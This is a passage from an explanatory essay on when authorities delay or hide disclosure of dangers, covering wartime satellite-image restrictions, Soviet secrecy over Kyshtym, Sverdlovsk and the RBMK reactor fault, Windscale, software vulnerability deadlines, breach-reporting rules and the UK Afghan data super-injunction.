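Governments still restrict pictures of wartime damage, often to keep a distant enemy from learning where its weapons landed, as in the balloon campaign. Israel requires journalists to submit reports on listed security subjects to a military censor. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, the censor also demanded prior approval for reports and pictures of missile strikes, including posts on social media.

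The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at targets around the Gulf. Gulf governments tried to suppress images of the Iranian drone attacks and detained dozens of residents and foreigners, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Iran had been blocking most Western media and nearly all communications since January, after an uprising.

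A ban on filming strikes can hide which areas are unsafe and let a government understate the damage, though it need not deprive people of a warning as the weather code did, because the sirens still sound. The military benefit of a ban fades quickly, since a picture is most useful to an attacker who is about to fire again. Ukraine has allowed for this since 2022 by asking journalists to wait three hours after a strike before publishing pictures of a civilian site, and twelve hours for a military one.

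Restrictions on satellite images during the Iran war lasted much longer. Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, normally gives customers new images within hours. On 6 March it imposed a 96-hour delay for the region. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that the company extended this to 14 days on 10 March to keep Iran from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians. On 4 April it began withholding images indefinitely at the American government's request, except for urgent needs or in the public interest. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* says the company expected this to last until the conflict ended. Vantor, its main American competitor, also limited access but said the government had not contacted it.

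The government can legally order such restrictions, a power known as "shutter control", but has never formally done so. In a 2020 revision of the rules, it promised to limit any such order to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. Those limits may not apply to a voluntary request, which the companies also find difficult to refuse because the government is one of their largest customers.

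There is a good case for a short delay in releasing satellite pictures, since a fresh picture of an air base could help Iran aim its next missile. But Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports, from leaked documents obtained by the *Financial Times*, that Iran bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases in the region. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from American companies. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told the magazine that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem, but he was not sure that an indefinite hold did. He suspected that the real reason for the indefinite hold was embarrassment.

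On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. Reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), many news organisations later reported that an American military investigation had also found the United States responsible. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat told GIJN that even a two-week delay in access to satellite images makes it harder to establish facts while events are still developing.

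The *Washington Post* checked satellite pictures released by Iran against older Planet images and free European ones. It counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had disclosed. But free images are often too coarse to identify a building or the weapon that hit it. Aid groups face the same problem, and the lack of images is most likely to endanger displaced people and refugees. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* opinion video that says the restrictions hinder efforts to assess the needs of displaced people and the safety of refugee camps.

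It is unclear how much of the restriction remains. According to a July headline in SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. But the November video described restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. It also reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked defence and intelligence officials for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, which could give the government more control over what those companies release.

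## How were accidents hidden in peacetime, and what did the hiding cost?

Governments that hid accidents in peacetime were usually protecting a weapons programme or an industry. Unlike wartime censors, they couldn't argue that an enemy would use the news in the next battle. The Soviet Union hid an explosion of nuclear waste, an anthrax leak and a dangerous fault in a type of power reactor.

### Kyshtym

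On 29 September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling had failed and the waste had dried out, leaving salts that exploded chemically. Mayak was not on any public map, so the accident took the name of the nearby town of Kyshtym. According to EUTERP, a European network for training in radiation protection, the authorities evacuated 10,000 people. About a thousand left within ten days, but most of the others stayed on contaminated land for at least eight months.

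IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, notes that vague reports of a catastrophe appeared in the Western press in 1958. The first serious claim came 18 years later from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. He mentioned the explosion in *Two decades of dissidence* (*New Scientist*, November 1976), an article mainly about Soviet scientists who opposed their government. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish", "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination".

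Lev Tumerman, another Soviet scientist who had emigrated, soon supported Medvedev's account. He wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* that December that he had passed through a closed, highly radioactive area 20 to 30 kilometres long while driving between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1961. Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland* quotes a description of "no villages, no towns, only chimneys of destroyed homes". This was good evidence of contamination, but a traveller could not tell what had caused it.

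*Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) describes how Medvedev then looked for proof in published Soviet ecology papers. The scientists had measured radioactive strontium in lakes, soil and animals over areas far too large to have been contaminated for an experiment. They did not say where they had worked, but the wildlife they described suggested the southern Urals, and the age of the contamination pointed to 1957 or 1958. Censors had kept the place and the cause out of the journals but had allowed the measurements to be published.

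Some American specialists remained sceptical, and a review in *Science* in 1979 questioned Medvedev's account. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, examined the Soviet literature themselves in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, their article in *Science* in July 1980, concluded that the accident "appears to have been confirmed". The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes their finding that a major airborne release had occurred within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958. The area was right, but the date was a few months late. They relied mostly on the same kind of papers as Medvedev, so their agreement was a good check on his reasoning but a weaker one on the underlying data.

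The CIA had separate evidence. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a newspaper report from November 1977, describes agency documents that the campaigner Richard Pollock made public. One from February 1961 indicated that people around Chelyabinsk generally knew of unusually many cancer cases there. Another informant described an explosion that shook buildings and left red dust on the trees, supposedly three years after the first accident. So the agency had held reports of a disaster for more than 15 years when Hill called the story fiction. The CIA could reasonably have doubted these reports, since they were informants' stories and the second explosion may be a garbled version of the first, but it could also have published the gist without naming anyone.

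The secrecy kept a useful lesson from other countries that stored liquid nuclear waste in tanks, including the United States. A transcript from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, shows Auerbach briefing its commissioners on the accident some two decades after it happened. They had to rely on what he had pieced together from ecology journals. The Soviet Union acknowledged the explosion in 1989. The plant's managers had known about it at once, so almost all of the 32-year delay was the government's choice.

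### Sverdlovsk

Early in 1980, Western newspapers reported that anthrax had broken out the previous spring in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Soviet journals replied that people had caught it from infected livestock, mostly by eating the meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Such an escape would have suggested a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed.

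The meat story was plausible because anthrax had circulated among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and reported 79 intestinal cases, 17 skin cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and found their account plausible, but wanted evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

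The city's behaviour in 1979 also fitted the story, but it is weak evidence that bad meat caused the outbreak. Officials put up posters about uninspected meat and burned what they confiscated at road checkpoints. Many of Sverdlovsk's health workers probably believed the story and would have acted this way whether or not it was true.

Meselson had been asking for years to visit Sverdlovsk, and his team got there in June 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists still had their notes on 42 autopsies, which indicated that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. A list drawn up to compensate families gave the names and addresses of 68 of the dead. The researchers added details from gravestones and hospital lists and interviewed survivors, relatives and friends. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues,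 1994) reports the resulting data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

The researchers knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. They mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 fell in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, bringing the total to 60 out of 66.

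The best clue to the date came from some apparent exceptions. Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the southern part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for military reservists at an army base beside the laboratory. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week.

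The researchers checked the wind at the city's airport, using weather records archived in Colorado, where the KGB could not confiscate them. Between the start of the classes and 4 April, when the first known patient fell ill, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed a wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died lay on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

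To explain the outbreak, bad meat would have had to reach people along a narrow line that happened to match the wind on one day. The animals that officials blamed were almost certainly victims of the same cloud. The first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first human case, though other papers mention a sheep slaughtered in late March.

The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quotes Meselson calling the study "definitive proof". That is fair for the source of the spores, but what the laboratory was doing with them is less clear, though Infection Control Today cites an account by the former Soviet scientist Ken Alibek that a faulty filter let them out of a production plant. The study also could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, was quoted in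 May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility.

For some victims, a delay of days mattered more than those 13 years. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the military did not notify the civilian authorities and that hospitals were told only to expect some kind of infectious disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. Meselson and colleagues list dates showing that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day, and that at least 27 of the 66 dead fell ill on 12 April or later.

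Antibiotics can prevent inhaled anthrax if people take them before symptoms begin. The city gave tetracycline to patients' households, which made sense if families had shared infected meat. But a patient's workmates, or strangers in the next street, had been in more danger than relatives who spent the day across town. About 7,000 people lived between the army base and a badly affected ceramics factory, and local clinics vaccinated some 47,000 that spring, so the city could probably have treated everyone at risk. This would not have saved everybody, since spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and people would have had to keep taking the drug. There is no public record of when the laboratory's staff discovered the leak, but if they knew on the first day, their silence probably led to dozens of deaths.

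### The reactor fault before Chernobyl

Soviet officials also hid information from the people who ran their nuclear power stations. The RBMK, a reactor built only in the Soviet Union, used graphite to sustain its chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, but steam absorbed fewer, so boiling could speed up the reaction and make still more steam. Engineers call this effect a *positive void coefficient*, and in the RBMK it became stronger as operators withdrew the control rods that slow the reaction.

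The rods also had a fault. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water aside and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. If most of the rods were fully raised, the emergency stop could increase the power before reducing it. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

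The first warning came on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel broke in Unit 1 at Leningrad, the first RBMK power station, and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the design recommended new calculations to test whether the emergency stop was adequate, and faster work on the steam effect. The Kurchatov Institute, whose scientists supervised the design, wanted a second, faster emergency stop. These proposals suggest that the experts knew the design was at fault. The main evidence for this is a 1991 Soviet report, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the inquiry, had worked at Chernobyl, so he may have been inclined to blame the designers, but he cites their own documents.

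After the Leningrad accident, the ministry made some changes, including richer fuel and better automatic controls, but it did not tell those in charge of the other plants the accident's real cause. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a new rule requiring operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that the emergency stop might fail without those rods.

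Start-up tests at the end of 1983 revealed the rod fault at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The scientists who supervised the design called the effect extremely dangerous. The chief designer wrote to all the RBMK plants that he intended to limit the number of rods operators could raise fully. He never imposed the limit, and the plants did not add it to their instructions. According to the IAEA report, many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

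They arose on 26 April 1986, while the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could keep the pumps running as it slowed down. The power had fallen well below the planned level, and the staff had raised almost all the control rods to keep the reactor going. An operator then pressed the emergency stop, for reasons that are still uncertain, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor.

Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August that an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff had caused the accident. They admitted part of the design problem, the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they left out the rod fault, and Soviet experts acknowledged it only in 1987, after Western analysts had worked it out. Some of those analysts had struggled to reproduce the surge from steam alone,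 so they looked for another cause.

The IAEA's nuclear safety advisers accepted most of the Soviet account in 1986, but in a later report, INSAG-7, they put more emphasis on the reactor's design. They called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the rod fault for so long without removing it. Some of the supposed violations, such as running at very low power, had not been against the rules. But the operators had broken the 15-rod rule and changed the test plan on the spot, and the advisers still considered critical decisions "most ill judged". Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that if a reactor could explode in conditions its operators could not avoid, the only answer was to prohibit its use.

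Secrecy was only partly to blame for this. The table lists the main problems separately, with a rough judgement of whether better-informed operators could have avoided each one.

| Problem | Main cause | Could informed operators have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam increased the power | Design | Partly, by staying away from low power |
| The emergency stop first added power | Design | Probably, by keeping more rods partly inserted |
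| Nothing shut the reactor down when too few rods remained | Design | Partly, by stopping it themselves |
| Staff changed the test plan | Operation | Perhaps, if they had known the danger |
| Nobody corrected the faults found in 1975 and 1983 | Management | No |

Secrecy mattered most for the emergency stop. The staff had every reason to think it would stop the reactor, and someone who knew otherwise would have been far more reluctant to raise nearly all the rods. The staff ignored the 15-rod rule, but that doesn't show they would also have ignored a warning about an explosion.

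But being open with the operators would not have made the reactor safe. Shteynberg's commission described how an automatic power reduction during normal operation could leave fewer than 15 rods in the core within about an hour. Any attempt to shut the reactor down after that might end in the same way. The people who could have ordered new rods already knew about the fault. They might have acted sooner under outside pressure, and INSAG-7 argues that an independent review would surely have exposed the design's deficiencies. Until 1984, however, the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the design.

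### Windscale

Eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor at Windscale in north-west England, which also made plutonium for bombs, caught fire and burned for 16 hours. Within days the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, and the ban eventually covered about 500 square kilometres. They could hardly have done this in secret, and it dealt with the main danger to the public, radioactive iodine in children's milk.

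Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry. *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the published version of his report, records that his committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and finished on 26 October 1957. On 8 November, 29 days after the fire, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, presented an official account to Parliament.

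According to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record, the account contained a "less technical version" of Penney's findings on the cause, his committee's report on how the authorities had protected workers and the public, and comments from independent medical experts. Macmillan also announced further inquiries into the technical lessons and the Atomic Energy Authority's organisation. Hansard (1958) records that the government published the technical report the following July, including recommendations for better instruments and changes to procedure.

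Macmillan told Parliament he wanted to give it "the fullest possible information", but he had told his cabinet that publishing Penney's original report would not be in the public interest. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that he ordered a rewrite and that officials tried hard to recover the copies already circulated. The original became public only in January 1988, under a rule that opened most government papers after 30 years.

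There are two explanations for his decision. The Authority's secretary said in 1988 that the main concern had been how full disclosure would look to the Americans, whose nuclear cooperation Britain wanted. *Windscale accident papers released*, a radio report by Taylor (1988), mentions warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. Both may be true. Congress still had to change the law before the two countries could share weapons secrets, and a damning public report would have helped opponents of the change. That may explain why British officials worried about the American reaction to publication even though they shared the inquiry's findings with an American atomic energy team.

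It is unclear how much safety information the public lost. Hansard (1988) records a minister saying that the newly opened files contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public, but much of that could have come out after 1957. Bellona, an environmental group critical of nuclear power, says that the suppressed report criticised the operators and the instruments and referred to an earlier accident in 1952. It also says that official estimates of the fire's effects on local people's health took 25 years to appear. Some of that delay may reflect the difficulty of the science, but people who had lived under the smoke had a strong claim to an early estimate, even a rough one.

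The secrecy over Windscale did less harm than the Soviet secrecy because the urgent warning came out quickly and the technical lessons followed within nine months. The public mainly lost the chance to judge how well the Authority had run the reactor. When an MP asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee to investigate future accidents, he replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. Those ties were a good reason to let outsiders read the original report.

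### Accidents that never became public

Historians can count only the hidden accidents that came to light, so these cases are not a fair sample. Kyshtym surfaced because a biologist went into exile and Soviet ecologists kept publishing. If the KGB had found the pathologists' notes, or the Soviet Union had survived, the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak might still be in dispute. Penney's report was released under a fixed rule. The Leningrad accident got a thorough public examination only after Chernobyl.

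Severe accidents are also harder to hide, so known cases probably exaggerate the harm a typical hidden accident does. Suppose governments hid 10 severe accidents and 90 minor ones, and 8 of the severe ones and 9 of the minor ones later came to light. Nearly half of the known cases would be severe, compared with a tenth of all cases. Withheld lessons present a similar problem, because researchers search old files after a disaster but have much less reason to do so when no disaster followed.

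The known delays, however, are probably shorter than the average for all hidden accidents, because they exclude accidents that are still secret. An accident from 1979 that is still secret would already have been hidden for 47 years, longer than Kyshtym was.

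## When is delay justified, and who should decide?

Organisations that hide a danger sometimes say they are protecting the people it threatens, and sometimes they are right. A company that announces a hole in its software before it has a repair is telling criminals where to attack. The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Publication would give an adversary information it could use.
2. The harm from that would exceed the benefit of warning people.
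3. Somebody can protect the people at risk in the meantime.
4. The delay will end.

Each of these can fail. If the adversary already knows, silence keeps only the potential victims ignorant. It may also be possible to publish a warning without details that would help the adversary, as American officials could have done with the balloon bombs. The benefit of a warning is easy to underestimate, because people in danger think of precautions that officials don't. Someone who knows that her address has leaked may move, change her phone number or stay with relatives. Interim protection often reaches only some of those at risk, leaving the others unwarned and unprotected. A reason for waiting a month is often as good a month later, so short extensions can add up to years without anyone having decided to wait that long.

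The people who decide whether to delay disclosure often work for the body that made the mistake. Even an honest official whose department would be embarrassed by publication will probably find the dangers of publishing more convincing than an outsider would, and secrecy excludes outsiders who might disagree. But these officials may be the only people who know what the adversary knows, so an outside decision-maker has to rely on their evidence and needs some way to test it.

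### Software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can publish it immediately, but this helps attackers before a repair, or *patch*, exists. The researcher can instead tell only the maker, but the maker may then do nothing for years. *Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not a patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, which has become the common choice.

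Project Zero adjusts the deadline to the circumstances. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets only seven days, because secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from them. If the maker releases a patch within the 90-day deadline, the team normally holds back the details for another 30 days so that users can install it. A maker with a patch almost ready can have 14 extra days. Google introduced that grace period in 2015, after publishing a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Publishing early didn't help Windows users, but if Google had waited whenever a company asked, its deadline would have put little pressure on companies.

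Most makers meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen of Google counted 376 flaws that the team had reported under that deadline from 2019 to 2021. Makers had fixed 351 of them, or 93 per cent, and had declined to fix 14. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw that year was still unfixed after both the deadline and the grace period. These are Google's figures for its own programme, and they mostly concern large companies with security staff, so a small maker of internet cameras might do much worse.

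There is also independent evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly software makers patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Flaws were not made public at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of flaw that gets out early. The data are also from the early 2000s, when makers were less used to deadlines.

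Publicity carries risks too. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used decoy computers to record attacks. When a software maker patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can study a patch to find out what it repairs, so even a well-managed disclosure endangers people who are slow to update.

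The 90 days can be extended in a serious case. Project Zero told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors, in June 2017, and the details came out about seven months later, on 3 January 2018. That was six days before the agreed date, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and begun to guess the reason.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. Outsiders can therefore see who is responsible for the undisclosed flaw and how long the secrecy will last, while attackers learn very little because Project Zero still withholds the technical details.

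### Hacked companies and lost data

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has a stricter deadline for hacked companies. Since 18 December 2023, listed companies have had to report a material hack within four business days, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. A hack is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from when the company decides that the hack is material, which may be weeks after discovering it, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

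A company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It can postpone the announcement itself only if the Attorney General determines in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more, according to Department of Justice guidelines. The rule also allows a final 60 days in extraordinary national-security cases, after which only the SEC can grant more time. Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) notes that a pending request does not extend the deadline, so a company that has heard nothing after four business days must publish.

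The best-known use of the exception involved the telephone company AT&T. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. The incident affected nearly all its customers. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June, and AT&T announced the hack on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. In June 2024 Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions", but did not say how many. Without that number, nobody outside the department can judge whether the exception is rare, and the department could publish it without naming a company.

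The SEC rule exists to inform investors. Other laws require companies to tell the people whose data they have lost, and these laws seem to do some good. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the different times at which American states adopted these laws to measure their effect. It compares changes in the identity thefts consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1 per cent on average.

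That effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no significant effect. But the method may understate the benefit. A national company that has to notify customers in California will often notify those in other states too, which makes states with and without a law look more alike. People who receive a notice may also be more likely to report a theft.

A legal duty to report a breach doesn't guarantee prompt notice. Services Australia, which pays Australian welfare benefits and runs the public health insurance scheme, has 30 days to assess a suspected breach and must then report a serious one to the privacy regulator. According to iTnews, auditors found that between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it sent 117 of its 165 notices, or 71 per cent, at least 50 days after learning of the breach. In many recent breaches, impostors had tricked customers into giving up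 their passwords. A thief can use a password the same day, so a warning seven weeks later may be of little use.

These delays are hard to blame on an adversary. The ANAO, Australia's national auditor, found that the agency missed the 30-day limit in 2022–23 and 2023–24 and did not publicly report its breaches. An internal audit had pointed out the late assessments in September 2023. The agency marked the resulting recommendations as closed a month later, but the ANAO did not check whether the agency had carried them out. The agency met the limit in 2024–25.

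### The Afghan data order

A *super-injunction* is a court order that bans people from revealing certain information or that the order exists. Britain's Ministry of Defence lost control of the details of Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. A super-injunction then protected the ministry for 683 days. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) sets out most of the history.

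| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | An official sends a spreadsheet outside government, unaware that it holds the details of 18,766 applicants |
| 14 August 2023 | Someone posts part of the data on Facebook, and the ministry learns of the loss |
| 1 September 2023 | Mr Justice Robin Knowles grants the super-injunction |
| 23 November 2023 and 15 February 2024 | Mr Justice Chamberlain gives his reasons for continuing it |
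| 21 May 2024 | Chamberlain rules that it should end |
| 26 June 2024 | The Court of Appeal restores it |
| 15 July 2025 | The order ends, and the ministry notifies the applicants |

For the first 18 months the ministry did not know what had happened, so only the last 23 months of the delay were deliberate. It told the court it needed about four months to put protection in place. It had asked for an ordinary injunction, but Knowles decided that the order itself should also be secret. Sir Ben Wallace, the defence secretary who had sent the case to court, later told MPs that he had wanted a time-limited injunction and would not have backed a secret one (Bancroft, *Secret gagging order should not have been used*).

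In November 2023 Chamberlain accepted that there was a real risk that the Taliban did not yet know of the loss, and that news of it would lead them to the list and then to kill or injure many thousands of people. But he warned that ministers were making decisions about those people in a "scrutiny vacuum". In his February 2024 ruling, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited & Ors*, he considered how silence affected different groups. It might save a little over 4,000 people in Afghanistan whom the government had already agreed to bring to Britain, but it might endanger a much larger group who would never get such an offer, because they could not take precautions against a threat they had not heard of. The defence secretary had decided not to warn them. The ministry feared that a message to thousands of people would soon reach the Taliban.

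By May 2024, after lawyers for the media had questioned a ministry official, Chamberlain had changed his mind. In his ruling that month, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, he noted that about 20,000 people, counting families, might be offered a move to Britain, while the government planned to do almost nothing for some 80,000 others. The cost would be several billion pounds, and Parliament had not debated it. The ministry had expected the Taliban to hear of the loss within weeks or months. They apparently had not, so an order that judges had approved as a short one might now last for years.

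Chamberlain thought the ministry's assessments were honest but was wary of building one uncertain judgement on another. If three independent steps in an argument are each 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent (0.8³). A 51 per cent chance could still justify secrecy when thousands of lives are at stake, unless secrecy also endangers lives.

Vos, Singh and Warby (2024), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, decided that Chamberlain had not properly weighed the consequences of ending the order. The ministry had argued that publication would put everyone on the list in immediate danger, and that the possibility that the Taliban already had the list could not justify this danger. The appeal judges also kept the order's existence secret, in case a hostile reader worked out what it was about. A ministry witness had estimated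 a 25 to 35 per cent chance that merely mentioning an injunction would increase the risk.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagreed about. Let q be the chance that the Taliban already had the list, S the number of lives that silence would save if they did not, and L the number it would cost if they did, because people who could have hidden stayed where they were. Silence saves more lives than it costs if

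(1 − q) × S > q × L, or q < S ÷ (S + L)

If S and L are equal, silence is right only while q is below 50 per cent. If L is a ninth of S, silence is right until q reaches 90 per cent. The ministry believed that people could do very little with a warning, which makes L small. Chamberlain thought some could hide or travel to another part of the country, which makes L larger and makes it much more important whether the Taliban had the list. The calculation leaves out people who could have used a warning to prepare in case the Taliban got the list later, and the harm of making large decisions in secret.

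Secrecy considerably limited scrutiny by Parliament and auditors. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces debates, records that John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, was served with the order at the start of his briefing on 12 December 2023. He asked a parliamentary question about data breaches the next day and received what Chamberlain called a deliberately vague answer. According to a committee statement published by Wired-Gov, the ministry told one director at the National Audit Office that there was a secret matter, but forbade him to discuss it with his colleagues and did not tell him the likely cost.

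Larisa Brown of *The Times* told the court that the affair was hugely embarrassing for the government and could become an election issue. The Court of Appeal restored the order eight days before a general election. Nothing suggests the judges considered the election, but people voted without knowing about the breach or the plan to deal with it. Sandro (2025), in *Parliamentary Democracy under the Veil of Secrecy*, criticises the appeal court for treating accountability to Parliament as an afterthought.

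The order ended because the government finally had the assumption behind it checked. It asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had taken no part in the earlier decisions, to review the policy. He reported in June 2025 that the Taliban already had so much other data that obtaining the list was unlikely to change anyone's danger much, and that being on it was unlikely to be enough to make someone a target. The ministry and the media then agreed that the order could not continue (Chamberlain, 2025, *MoD v Global Media and others*).

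Rimmer's conclusion may be wrong, and even if it is right, it does not show that the fear was unreasonable in 2023. The Defence Committee published the report of its parliamentary inquiry, *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026), on 30 July. According to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group, the committee received evidence that the Taliban were still targeting people linked to Britain, and it refused to treat Rimmer's review as conclusive. The committee concluded that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but that this one lasted far too long and a similar review should have happened much sooner. Nobody can yet say whether the order prevented more deaths than it caused.

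The ministry estimates that its eventual warning reached 96 per cent of those affected. It did not tell them which of their details had leaked, and helpline staff spoke only English. In a survey of 231 people told that their data was compromised, 38 per cent found the security advice helpful. The ministry had had nearly two years to prepare that advice. In *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026), the ministry said it was learning the lessons and had improved its data protection.

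### End dates, outside deciders and direct warnings

The three systems differ in when a delay ends, who can extend it and whom they warn.

| | Software flaws (Project Zero) | SEC rule | Afghan order |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 90 days, with short extensions | Up to 120 days in stages, unless the SEC allows more | None, only review hearings |
| Who decides | The team that found the flaw | The Attorney General | Judges, mainly on the ministry's evidence |
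| Who gets a warning | The maker at once, users when the patch arrives | Customers, if other laws require it | Most applicants only when the order ended |

A fixed end date is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because it makes publication the default and requires the holder to justify any further delay. The Afghan order had regular hearings, but Chamberlain admitted that deciding on one extension at a time made it easy to lose sight of the total delay. A fixed date can be too rigid, as with the Windows flaw, so a short extension makes sense if someone other than the holder has to approve it.

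An outside decision-maker helps only if they have no stake in the secret and can test the evidence. Google has no reason to hide Microsoft's flaws, though as a competitor it might want to publish them. The Attorney General can be fairly neutral about a company's reputation, but less so about a hack that embarrasses the government. The British judges were independent, but they relied on the ministry's written evidence for eight months before anyone questioned a witness, and on its view of the danger for another year after that.

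Direct warning works best when few people are at risk, since a secret shared with thousands will probably get out. The ministry's own advisers thought it could manage the risk of contacting the small group in most danger. When it is impossible to warn everyone safely, whoever decides should count the lack of a warning as a harm of the delay that grows with time.

By these standards, a four-month order in September 2023 would have been defensible if someone independent had reviewed the risk before any renewal. The later extensions are much harder to defend, because nobody outside the ministry had reviewed the risk. The Defence Committee wants the government to publish principles for future orders, including periodic reassessment, outside challenge as soon as it is safe, and minimum standards for telling Parliament. Officials had already proposed a parliamentary committee to oversee sensitive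 defence work, but The Independent reported that MPs thought the plan was "moving far too slowly".

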